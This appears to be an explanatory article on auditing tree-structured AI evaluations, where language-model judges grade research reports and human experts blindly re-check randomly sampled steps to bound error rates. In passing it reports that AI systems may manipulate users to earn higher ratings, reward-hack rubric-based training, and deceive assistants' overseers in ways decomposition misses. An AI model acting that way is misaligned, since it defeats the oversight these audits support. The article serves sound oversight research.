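# Auditing recursive AI evaluation with expert checks of randomly sampled steps

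## Recursive evaluation and the idea of auditing a sample of it

Recursive evaluation is a method of judging a large or difficult piece of work by splitting the judgement into smaller ones, splitting those again where they are still too hard, and combining the results into one verdict. Two groups of AI researchers set out versions of it in 2018, as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not assess on their own. In the versions that developers use today, language models make the small judgements. One way to check whether the final verdicts are right is to audit a sample of the steps. Human experts re-judge steps chosen at random, then use statistics to draw conclusions about the rest.

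### Work that people cannot judge directly

Developers often have people rate an AI system's behaviour, then train the system towards behaviour that earns higher ratings. This doesn't work well when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give several reasons why that happens in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The work may be very technical, like machine code, or too complex to take in, like a corporate network. Its effects may also come late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and their examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

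In some of these cases, evaluators can wait for results, but this is slow. A city that judges transit designs by how they turn out waits about ten years for each answer. Relying on something easy to measure instead is risky. For example, a system rewarded for how satisfied its users say they are may manipulate them into giving high ratings.

Some work is also too long for a human judge to check in full. AI agents now write research reports that synthesize scientific literature. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a report may contain hundreds of claims, and that checking just one can take hours. An expert might manage any one of those checks, but checking every claim would be too expensive.

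### Two proposals from 2018

Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns from a person's feedback to predict how that person would rate a piece of behaviour, and an AI agent then trains on its ratings. In the recursive version, the user first trains an agent, A1, on a narrow task that the user can judge alone. A1 then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent, A2, for instance by summarising material or solving a sub-problem. A2 helps with A3, and so on. In one of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent reviews the paper for the user, checking whether the experiments ran correctly, whether the paper is clear and new, and whether it reflects the results. These checks are usually much easier than writing the paper.

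The scheme depends on work being easier to judge than to do. It also depends on an exhaustive list of questions, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect of the work that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate, so that small mistakes by A1 lead to larger ones in A2. They argued that a bound on this growth would make it possible to justify trust in the whole hierarchy step by step, as in a proof by induction.

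Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification slightly earlier, and Leike and colleagues regard their own scheme as an instance of it. A person, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer alone. H picks a useful subquestion and passes it to a copy of an AI system, X. After several rounds of this, H answers the original question using the sub-answers. X is then trained to give H's assisted answer directly, and the improved X helps H with harder questions. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work.

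In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program played the part of H instead of a person, on five toy problems. In one problem, X had to find where an element lands after a permutation has acted on it up to 63 times. The program repeatedly halved the problem. For example, to find where the element lands after 32 steps, the program first found where it lands after 16, then did the same again from there. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. In the permutation problem, though, the assisted answers at one depth were slightly less accurate than X's own answers one level below, because each relied on several of those answers being right. This is a small example of the error accumulation that Leike and colleagues worried about.

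OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, gives two assumptions behind it. A person must be able to identify the smaller components of a task, and must be able to do very small instances of it, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. An audit of sampled steps depends just as much on the second assumption. Auditors also need a saved record of the tree of questions, which amplification does not supply. Amplification uses the tree only for training and then discards it, and the trained model may end up solving the problem in some other way.

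### AI judges and grading trees in 2025 and 2026

Tests of the 2018 proposals remain limited, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes, but splitting a judgement into small parts has become routine. Usually an AI judge, a language model that grades or accepts work, decides whether the output meets each criterion in an explicit list called a rubric. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, describe rubrics as standard both for testing AI agents and for computing the rewards that train them. They tested 18 models on 2,458 individual criteria with human labels, measuring balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the work meets and on criteria that it does not. The highest balanced accuracy was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on long records of coding work.

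Many developers arrange the criteria in a tree. In *DeepRubric* (2026), an AI judge scores a research report from 0 to 4 on every criterion at the bottom of an evidence tree, and the scores serve as a training signal. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) proposes a fixed graph of rules for combining the criterion verdicts, so that the model no longer has to apply those rules implicitly. It is less clear whether a tree improves the judging itself. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), trees helped a model write better criteria, but a judge that worked down the tree from the top did no better than one that used a flat list. Some agents now also build trees of work by handing subtasks to copies of themselves. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, observe that these subtasks come with no correct answer to check against, and that calling a judge at every one is expensive.

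### The example: 1,000 reports and 31,000 judgements

Suppose an AI system has written 1,000 research reports, and AI judges decide which of them pass. Each report has five sections, and the judges check five claims in each section. A section passes only if every claim in it holds, and the report passes only if every section passes. The evaluation tree is the record of all these judgements. Each judgement is a node, linked to the smaller judgements it relied on. A node with no smaller judgements under it is a leaf, so the leaves here are the claim checks. All nodes at the same distance from the top form a level.

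| Level | Nodes per report | Nodes in all | Question in a local check | Question in a subtree check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 1 | 1,000 | Given the five section verdicts, is the final verdict right? | Is the report sound, judged from scratch? |
| Section verdict | 5 | 5,000 | Given the five claim verdicts, is the section verdict right? | Is the section sound, judged from scratch? |
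| Claim check | 25 | 25,000 | Does the claim hold? | Does the claim hold? |
| Total | 31 | 31,000 | | |

A top-level error is a wrong final verdict, and the top-level error rate is the share of final verdicts that are wrong. A local error is a node whose verdict would be wrong even if all the smaller verdicts beneath it were right. The difference matters because most wrong verdicts high in a tree may be inherited from wrong verdicts below them. Suppose the AI judge accepts a false claim about a drug trial in section two of a report whose other claims are all true. It then wrongly passes both the section and the report, but the only local error is at the leaf, where it accepted the claim.

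An expert can therefore audit a node in two ways. In a local check, the expert takes the verdicts beneath the node as given and judges whether the node's own verdict is right. In a subtree check, the expert judges the question at the node from scratch, including everything beneath it. In the drug-trial case, a local check of the section finds nothing wrong, because a section with five accepted claims should pass. A subtree check finds the false claim if the expert is good enough. The two checks are the same at a leaf. At the top, a subtree check means judging the entire report, which is the work the tree was supposed to save people from doing.

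Local errors can occur above the leaves in this example, even though a short program could apply the pass rule without mistakes. Suppose that section two rests on a sixth claim that no one listed. The five claim verdicts can all be correct while the section is unsound, so the section verdict has a local error. Leike and colleagues had this gap in mind when they asked for an exhaustive decomposition, and an expert will notice it only with access to the section's text. The review *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes such a gap in an experiment where delegating subtasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously was lost in the decomposition.

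### Why the expert works alone

In an expert audit, a qualified person judges a sampled node without AI assistance and without having seen the AI verdict. These conditions make the audit slower and more expensive, but they help it estimate how often the AI judge is wrong. An auditor who starts from the judge's answer tends to stay close to it, and any error the auditor adopts is left out of the estimate. An auditor who consults another language model runs a similar risk, because that model may make the same mistakes as the judge.

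The pull can be very strong, depending on the task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations. When workers had no help, their majority choices matched 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When other workers saw those suggestions first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. This made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and spurious labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Specialists checking facts might be swayed less than these crowdworkers, whose task left a lot of room for interpretation.

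*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that they were told an AI had taken from company reports. They caught 82% of the planted errors that confused two digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the accounting rules. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Since every participant saw a suggested figure, the experiment cannot separate the influence of the suggestion from the difficulty of the rules.

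Blind checks of this sort are practicable on a modest scale. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) reports one: three annotators independently judged 30 randomly chosen items for each benchmark and type of noise, and none of them saw the verdicts of the AI reviewers. (They were members of the research team, so blind but hardly disinterested.)

However, auditors are less accurate when they work alone. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level specialists. Working unaided in their own fields, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they weighed arguments from AI verifiers against the verdicts already on record. Auditors with the unaided error rate could not certify a judge that is wrong on only one claim in twenty.

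### What a sample would have to show

If experts could judge whole reports, they could audit the evaluation simply by drawing some reports at random, judging each from scratch, and comparing their judgments with the automatic ones. *SCALECUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, describes a similar audit in which experts reviewed a random sample of 160 task attempts and agreed with the automatic judge on 82.5% of them. Auditing nodes is for cases where experts can judge the pieces but judging the whole is impossible or impractical.

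An audit of randomly sampled nodes does not directly show how many of the 1,000 final verdicts are wrong. Suppose that experts run local checks on 300 nodes, drawn at random from all 31,000, and find 3 local errors. The best estimate is then that 1% of nodes, or about 310, contain one. Those errors might be spread over 310 different reports or, in principle, confined to ten reports with every node wrong. Some errors will also leave the final verdict correct. For example, a report with two false claims still fails, as it should, if the judge misses one and catches the other. Only about 10 of the 300 sampled nodes would be final verdicts, far too few to estimate the error rate of final verdicts directly.

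No published study appears to have tested the whole scheme, in which AI judgements form a tree, unaided experts audit a random sample of its nodes, and the resulting bound on the final verdicts is checked for accuracy. *QUEST* (2026) comes closest. It describes AI-generated research tasks with a rubric tree for each, a human audit of 200 randomly chosen tasks, and a comparison of 110 of the automatic evaluators' judgements with human ones. However, its purpose was to vet training data, and its trees give partial credit, so a wrong node affects only its own branch. In the example here, one wrong node can make the whole report fail.

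The available evidence comes from several separate kinds of work. Probability and sampling theory relate errors at single steps to errors in the top-level evaluation, and show how many audits a given bound requires. Complexity theorists have studied proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few random places. Election officials audit random samples of ballots to confirm results. Machine-learning researchers have used small sets of human labels to correct the scores of AI judges, searched for the step where a long chain of work went wrong, and compared checks of parts with checks of the whole, in one case on summaries of entire books. Studies such as the one by Huang and colleagues measure how far the experts can be trusted.

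## From errors at single steps to errors in the final verdict

The share of wrong final verdicts is at most the average number of local errors per report. This holds however the tree combines its verdicts, and whether or not the errors are independent. The bound requires an audit that covers every kind of local error, but experts who re-judge only the leaves always miss one kind.

### Why a wrong verdict needs a faulty step

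If no node in a report's tree has a local error, the final verdict is right. The proof works upwards from the leaves.

1. A leaf has no verdicts beneath it, so a leaf without a local error is simply right. All 25 claim verdicts are therefore right.
2. Each section verdict rests on five claim verdicts, which are right by step 1. The section has no local error, so its verdict is right too.
3. The final verdict rests on five section verdicts, which are right by step 2. It has no local error either, so it is right.

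For a taller tree, the argument repeats the same kind of step once for each extra level, so it is a proof by induction, the form of argument that Leike and colleagues hoped for.

It follows that a wrong final verdict always comes with at least one local error. Someone who could recognise wrong verdicts could find such an error by starting at the final verdict and checking the verdicts directly beneath it. If one of those were wrong, they would move down to it and check again. The search must end at a wrong verdict with no wrong verdicts directly beneath it, which is a local error. Shapiro introduced this way of debugging programs in 1983, and *Truth versus information in logic programming* (2013) states the principle for any finite tree of computations. *Correctness and completeness of logic programs* (2014) applies it to a faulty sorting program. One step inserted 1 into the list [3] and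 got [3, 1], which is out of order. Both results that the step relied on were correct, so the bug was in the step itself.

Nobody can take this walk in recursive evaluation, because it starts with recognising that the final verdict is wrong. Finding the faulty step may also be infeasible. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that even the AI systems debating them cannot feasibly locate. A random audit only has to estimate how common faulty steps are, not find the faulty step in any particular report. It can make that estimate provided that experts recognise a faulty step when they check one.

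### Adding up the error rates

Every report with a wrong final verdict contains at least one local error. So if the 1,000 reports contain 85 local errors in total, at most 85 reports can have a wrong final verdict. Dividing both numbers by 1,000 shows that the top-level error rate is at most the expected number of local errors per tree.

To get that expected number, one adds up the local error rates of all the nodes. Suppose that the AI judges make a local error in 0.2% of claim checks, 0.5% of section verdicts and 1% of final verdicts. Then the sum is

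25 × 0.002 + 5 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.085,

and at most 8.5% of the final verdicts are wrong. If the errors were independent, a report would escape all of them with probability 0.998^25 × 0.995^5 × 0.99, or about 0.918. That leaves about 8.2% of reports with at least one local error. The two figures are close because few reports would have two errors.

Errors that cluster in the same reports bring the figure down further. In the extreme case, every local error falls in a report whose final step is also faulty, and only 1% of reports contain an error. An audit that estimates only the error rates cannot distinguish these cases, so it can only guarantee that the figure is at most 8.5%.

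Adams and Levine, writing on probability and deductive logic, stated in 1975 that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Here the premises are 31 statements of the form "this node has no local error", and the conclusion is that the final verdict is right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the same sum to part of a safety case, a structured argument that deploying an AI system is acceptably safe. That part had only seven components, and 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each. The paper mistakenly lists independence among the assumptions behind the sum. Independence is needed to multiply the confidences, not to add the uncertainties.

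For a tree of 31 nodes, the average local error rate would have to be about 0.16% to bring the bound down to 5%. The best judge of research reports in the tests by Peng and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. If it were wrong on 5.3% of claims, the average report would contain 1.3 wrong claim verdicts, and the bound would exceed 100% and be useless. Even if errors were independent, about three reports in four would contain at least one wrong claim verdict.

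It may seem more natural to average the reliability of the steps. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, compared several rules on records of AI agents at work. A language model split the claim that an agent had succeeded into smaller claims that all had to hold, then stated its confidence in each leaf. On 192 records of enterprise software tasks, the average gap between overall confidence and actual success was 0.51 when they averaged the leaf confidences. It was 0.22 when they added the doubts and 0.13 when they multiplied the confidences. Averaging does badly because many strong leaves make up for a weak one, although the weak one alone can sink the task. Adding the doubts gives the lowest confidence that the leaf figures permit, so it is cautious by design. (The confidences came from the model itself, so this is evidence about the combining rules and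 not about audits.)

### Three kinds of local error

A local error at a leaf is a wrong answer to one of the smallest questions, as when the AI judge accepts the false claim about a drug trial. Above the leaves, an error of splitting occurs when the smaller questions would not settle the larger one even if every answer were correct. An error of combination occurs when the questions are sufficient and the answers are correct, but the judge draws the wrong verdict from them.

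Combination errors are the easiest to prevent, since a program can apply a fixed rule. They appear when a language model does the combining. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) catalogues mistakes by AI verifiers, including accepting a criterion that requires two conditions after confirming only one. The rule itself can also be unclear. Engineers often draw safety arguments as trees of claims, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that experts have to judge how the parts of a split claim combine logically. One expert may think all the parts must hold, while another thinks any one is enough.

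Splitting errors are harder to deal with. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent write a list of criteria for a coding task and a second model judge each proposed solution against it. They distinguish errors in choosing the criteria from errors in judging solutions against them. The list can leave out something the task requires or include something a correct solution doesn't need. Under the pass rule in the example, a missing question can let an unsound section through, and an unnecessary one can fail a sound section.

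King and colleagues had three AI models rate the splits in 300 of their trees for whether the smaller claims covered the larger one and whether each part was necessary. On coding tasks, the smaller claims covered the larger one in 92% to 99% of the splits written by GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the rater, and in 67% to 82% of those written by a smaller model, Qwen-3.8 27B. Unnecessary parts were more common than gaps in coverage. On the enterprise tasks, only 65% to 80% of the parts in GPT-5.6 Sol's splits were necessary, and 42% to 64% of those in Qwen's.

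These percentages are not local error rates, because a missing question leads to a wrong verdict only when its answer would have been unfavourable, and most of the answers might not have been. Still, they make a local error rate of 0.5% per section look optimistic when a language model writes the splits.

### A question that nobody asked

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a tree that reaches the wrong verdict even though every leaf is right. A user asks an AI agent to add a Total column to one sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets alone. The evaluation checks whether the sheet has a new column labelled Total, whether each total equals the sum of its row, and whether the other sheets are unchanged. One agent calculates the totals correctly but pastes them in as fixed values instead of formulas. The work passes all three checks,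 but if the user later corrects a monthly figure, the total for that row will be wrong.

Experts could audit every leaf in this tree and find no error, because the column is there, the sums are right, and the other sheets are unchanged. The error is in the step from these three favourable answers to the verdict that the job is done. An expert can find it only by asking whether the three questions are enough, which requires the user's request and the workbook. A subtree check at the top would also reveal the problem, but only because an expert who judges the workbook from scratch has to decide what to look for.

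Debuggers of logic programs face a similar problem. *Truth versus information in logic programming* explains that they find the cause of a wrong answer by searching the tree of steps that produced it, but need a different kind of tree to find why a program missed an answer.

Safety engineers handle this problem by treating the split into smaller claims as a claim that itself needs justification. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires anyone writing a safety argument to add and justify a "side claim" that the smaller claims entail the larger one. Barrett and colleagues followed this method, and four of the seven components in their sum were side claims. The equivalent in the 31,000-node example is to record the list of questions at each section and at the top of each report, and to include those nodes in the audit.

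Other methods look for missing questions before the evaluation starts. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes a response to satisfy the current criteria, a reviewer lists what the response still lacks, and another model turns the valid gaps into new criteria. Hasanbeig and colleagues compare several attempts at the same task, because a difference that no criterion captures may point to a missing question. On 27 spreadsheet tasks where attempts from three different AI models led to a revision, the revised criteria covered 48.6% of the corrections the benchmark required, up from 38.5%, but still missed about half. Revisions based on a single attempt brought no such gain.

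Omissions are especially dangerous if developers train the AI system on the verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a model before and after it was trained to meet a list of criteria, most of them about whether a response contained certain things. Three AI judges that did not see the criteria rated the trained model's responses as more complete, but worse on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance, safety and overall quality. A splitting step that rarely caused wrong verdicts before training may cause many afterwards, so an audit done before training would no longer apply.

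### Local checks and subtree checks

Local checks and subtree checks of the same node take very different amounts of expert time. Suppose an expert needs two hours to check a claim, and half an hour to check both whether a section or final verdict follows from the verdicts beneath it and whether a question is missing.

| | Local check | Subtree check |
|---|---|---|
| Finds | Errors made at this node | A wrong verdict at this node, wherever the error began |
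| Misses | Wrong verdicts that the node inherited | Errors further down that left this verdict right |
| Expert time for a section | Half an hour | 10.5 hours |
| Expert time for a final verdict | Half an hour | 53 hours |
| Error rate for sections in the example | 0.5% | Up to 1.5% |
| Error rate for final verdicts in the example | 1% | Up to 8.5% |

Local checks of all 31 nodes in one report would also take 53 hours, so splitting the audit into small steps does not reduce the time needed to check a report completely. But it lets experts spread the same hours over 31 nodes drawn from different reports, and no single expert has to understand an entire report. Small checks may also be easier to get right. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that an AI model was better at judging whether one named error invalidates a mathematical solution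 than at judging the entire solution.

Only subtree checks at the top measure the top-level error rate directly. Subtree checks lower down don't separate errors made at a node from errors it inherited. In the example, up to 1.5% of section verdicts are wrong, but the section step itself causes the error in only 0.5% of them. A developer who relied on subtree checks might spend months improving the section step when most of the errors began with the claims. Adding up subtree errors across levels also counts the same mistake several times, because one false claim can make its own verdict, the section verdict and the final verdict wrong. In the example, the sum would be 21% instead of 8.5%, which is still a valid upper limit but looser than necessary.

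King and colleagues describe a case in which the only local error, at one leaf, made the final verdict wrong. An agent tried to create a support case with a status that the system did not accept, then corrected the status and finished the task. The language model that gathered the evidence recorded the failed attempt but not the correction, so the leaf about following company policy received a confidence of 0.10. The other two main claims had confidences of 0.95 and 0.93, but the overall confidence fell to 0.08, even though the agent had completed the task.

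An expert who notices that an accepted claim is false while checking a section should note it but still judge the section as if the recorded verdicts were true. The audit already accounts for that error at the claim level, so marking the section verdict wrong because of it would inflate the error estimate for sections.

Sometimes that is impossible because an earlier mistake has led the AI judge to ask a senseless question. For instance, it might wrongly decide that a study was a randomised trial, then ask whether the researchers had assigned patients to groups properly. *A three-valued semantics for logic programmers* describes a program debugging method that labels such steps "inadmissible", rather than "correct" or "erroneous". When a wrong result depends on an inadmissible step and no erroneous ones, the method traces the bug to the node that relied on the inadmissible step. An audit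 could do the same, and count a senseless question as an error of splitting.

### Strict and robust aggregation

The pass rule in the example is a form of strict aggregation, under which one wrong smaller verdict can make the larger verdict wrong. Nie and colleagues apply the same standard to mathematical solutions, where one substantial error invalidates the whole solution. Under robust aggregation, the result stays the same when a small fraction of the smaller verdicts are wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example in which two-thirds of published studies support a drug's efficacy. If fewer than one-sixth of all the studies have critical flaws, the majority still favours the drug. Some proof systems work only for computations that are stable in this way.

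Suppose that a section passes if at least four of its five claims hold, and that all five are in fact true. It then takes two wrong claim verdicts to fail the section. If errors are independent, two or more occur in about 0.004% of sections. The claims then add only about 0.02 percentage points to the bound for a report instead of 5, and the total falls from 8.5% to about 3.5%. Nearly all of what remains comes from the section and final steps, where the new rule does not protect against errors such as a missing question.

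If the errors are not independent, the gain is smaller. Each failure requires two wrong claim verdicts, so there are at most half as many failures as wrong verdicts. The claims therefore contribute at most 2.5 percentage points, and the bound is 6%. This worst case occurs when errors come in pairs, for example because two claims cite a source that the judge misread. Sections near the threshold get no protection. If only three of the five claims are true, one wrongly accepted claim is enough to pass the section.

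The same is true when several AI judges vote on one question. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) considers three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6.1% of the time. (The review gives 5.7%, which leaves out the cases where all three are wrong.) With a correlation of 0.6, which the review uses for models of the same family, the figure rises to 11.4%. If the errors are fully correlated, voting does not help.

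How tied votes are counted also affects the error in the final verdict. In an exploratory analysis, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) combined four AI judges to compare two agents on customer conversations, and the judges split two against two on 27% of the conversations. Counting ties as rejections put the estimated gap between the agents off by 0.5 points for retail conversations, while counting them as acceptances exaggerated that gap by 8.3 points.

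Some trees produce a score instead of a pass or fail. Gerek and colleagues report the weighted share of criteria that a solution meets. For such a score, the error rates average instead of adding up. If 0.2% of criterion verdicts are wrong, the score is off by at most 0.2 points out of 100 on average, however many criteria there are. If the developer sets a pass mark, though, even a small error can change the result for work close to it. A requirement missing from the list of criteria does not affect the score.

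### Errors that cancel

The bound works in one direction only, because the final verdict can be right despite local errors, some of which cancel each other out. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that a wrong cell reference in a spreadsheet can be offset by another error, so the totals are still right. In the example, an AI judge might wrongly reject a true claim, and the judge of the section might then ignore the pass rule and accept the section anyway, which would make the section verdict right only by luck. Local checks would find an error at both nodes, while a subtree check of the section would find none.

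Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, prove a precise version of this for models that predict probabilities over a tree of categories, such as groups of diseases subdivided by severity. They show that the error in the predicted value of a decision is exactly the sum of contributions from the tree's branching points. Contributions of +0.1 at one branching point and −0.1 at another add up to zero, so the paper measures each contribution before adding them up.

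A faulty tree can look reliable while its errors cancel out. For example, the claim judge might often reject true claims while the section judge routinely overrides it. A developer who audits only final verdicts may then see very few errors. If the developer replaces the claim judge with a more accurate one, the section judge will keep overriding rejections that are now correct, and unsound sections will start to pass.

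## How many audits are needed, and where to spend them

When experts find no errors in a random sample of nodes, they have shown that errors are rare, but not that there are none. At 95% confidence, the number of error-free checks needed to rule out a given error rate is about 3 divided by that rate. Supporting the 8.5% bound on wrong final verdicts takes roughly 1,100 checks. An audit that also certifies an error rate for each level needs about three times as many. The total expert hours depend heavily on a few dozen checks at the top of the tree.

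### When the experts find no errors

Suppose that a share p of all nodes contain a local error, and that experts check n nodes chosen at random. Each check comes back clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out the rate p at 95% confidence, the experts need enough checks to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

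The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The exact formula gives 299 checks for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only rates above about 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand, a test with 520 prompts will find no harmful responses 59% of the time.

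The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of nodes. An audit of a million reports needs about as many checks as an audit of 1,000, and fewer are needed only when the sample is a large part of the whole. The formula assumes that experts recognise every local error they are shown.

An evaluation can meet the 8.5% bound and still fail the audit. For 31 nodes per report, the bound allows an average local error rate of 0.085 / 31, or about 0.274%, and the formula gives 1,092 checks. An audit of that size would find no errors only 5% of the time if the true rate were exactly 0.274%, and about 70% of the time if there were one local error per 100 reports. A developer who expects a few errors can plan a larger audit that allows some errors. Allowing one takes 1,729 checks, and an evaluation with one local error per 100 reports would then pass about 89% of the time.

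The experts have to choose the sample size before they start. If they extend the sample every time it contains an error, until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Audits that stop as soon as there is enough evidence need different statistics, such as those in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), which remain valid even when the AI judges are badly biased.

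### When they find some

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published exact confidence limits for an error rate in 1934. Their one-sided upper limit is the error rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing as few errors as the experts found, or fewer. When the experts find no errors, this limit is the formula above. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that Clopper and Pearson's method is the only popular frequentist one that leads to the rule of three.

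In the earlier example, experts checked 300 nodes and found 3 local errors, so the best estimate was 1%. The exact upper limit is 2.56%. Hoeffding's inequality, another common tool, gives a limit by adding a fixed margin to the estimate:

limit = estimate + √(ln 20 / 2n) = 0.01 + √(2.996 / 600) ≈ 8.1%.

Hoeffding's limit is more than three times as high because its margin doesn't depend on how many errors the experts found. The margin has to be wide enough for an error rate near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, while halving the exact limit takes only twice as many when the experts find no errors.

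The difference grows when the experts multiply the limit by 31 to get the number of local errors per report. For a uniform sample of 1,092 nodes, the limits are:

| Errors found | Best estimate, per 100 reports | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 115 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 13.4 | 118 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 123 |

Hoeffding's limit gives no useful bound on the share of wrong final verdicts here, because it comes out at 100% or more. To support the 8.5% bound with it, the experts would need about 199,000 checks that find no errors, and there are only 31,000 nodes. It is still useful where a check yields a score, like the 0 to 4 in *DeepRubric*, because the binomial formula covers only right or wrong.

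Approximations based on the normal curve err in the other direction, by understating the uncertainty. If the sample contains no errors, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the experts had proved the evaluation perfect. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, uses exact limits when there are very few failures or the sample is very small. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates how much wider exact intervals are and how much larger a sample they need. Methods that need smaller samples reach the stated confidence only on average and fall below it for some error rates, so an audit meant to provide a guarantee should use exact intervals.

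### Three audits that support the same bound

If the experts find no errors, at least three designs support the 8.5% bound at 95% confidence: certifying each level separately, drawing one uniform sample from all the nodes, or checking every node of a few randomly chosen trees.

To certify the levels separately, the experts must show that local errors affect at most 0.2% of claim checks, 0.5% of section verdicts and 1% of final verdicts, the rates that add up to 8.5%. Each level is a stratum, a group of nodes that the experts sample on its own. Each certificate could be wrong, so the experts divide the 5% risk equally among the three. This replaces ln 20, about 3.0, with ln 60, about 4.1. The audit then needs 2,046 claim checks, 817 section checks and 408 final-verdict checks, or 3,271 in all. (The last figure could be 310, since there are only 1,000 final verdicts and the experts need not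 check any of them twice.)

A uniform sample gives every node the same chance of selection. The experts only need to show that the average local error rate is at most 0.274%, which takes the 1,092 checks calculated above.

The whole-tree audit works because a report without local errors has a correct final verdict. If more than 8.5% of reports contained a local error, the chance that n randomly chosen reports had none would be below 0.915^n. This bound falls below 5% at 34 reports, and checking every node in 34 reports takes 34 × 31 = 1,054 checks. That is close to the other design's 1,092 because both designs need about 3 / 0.085, or 35, checks for each of the 31 node positions in a tree.

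Separate certificates require three times as many checks, partly because dividing the risk among three levels adds about 37%. An audit that counts only if all three samples are clean could avoid dividing the risk, because an evaluation with too high an error rate at any level would still have to pass that level's own test. This audit would need 2,394 checks, but an error found at one level would leave the experts with no certificates for the other two.

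The other reason is that each level's sample must rule out a high error rate at that level on its own. The uniform sample limits only the sum. An evaluation with local errors in 0.3% of claim checks, 0.2% of section verdicts and no final verdicts would pass, because these also add up to 8.5%. Separate certification is meant to reject it, since the claim checks are over their limit. Choosing different limits for the levels would barely change the total number of checks, because the limits in the example already bring it within ten checks of the smallest possible total.

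The extra checks give an error rate for each level, which a developer needs to compare levels and decide which one to repair. The first reason Cochran (1977) lists in *Sampling Techniques* for dividing a population into strata is to get known precision for each part, which he recommends treating as a population in its own right. Either of the designs with fewer checks is enough to support the overall bound.

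### Where the hours go

Checks at different levels can take very different amounts of time. The last section supposed that claims were hard to check, at two hours each, but in other work the steps above them are the hard ones. Suppose a claim takes 10 minutes to look up, and a local check of a section takes an hour because the expert has to read it and think about which questions are missing. A final verdict takes eight hours because the expert has to read the entire report.

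| Design | Claim checks | Section checks | Final-verdict checks | All checks | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each level separately | 2,046 | 817 | 408 | 3,271 | 4,422 |
| Uniform sample | About 881 | About 176 | About 35 | 1,092 | About 605 |
| 34 whole trees | 850 | 170 | 34 | 1,054 | 584 |

In the uniform sample, final verdicts make up 3% of the checks but take 282 of the 605 hours, almost half. Separate certificates take seven times as many hours as the uniform sample, with only three times as many checks, because they require 408 final-verdict checks instead of 35. Loosening the limits at the levels where each check takes longest would reduce those hours. If the experts allowed errors in 3.4% of final verdicts and tightened the limit for claims to about 0.1%, the total for separate certificates would fall to roughly 2,400 hours, and the limits would still add up to 8.5%.

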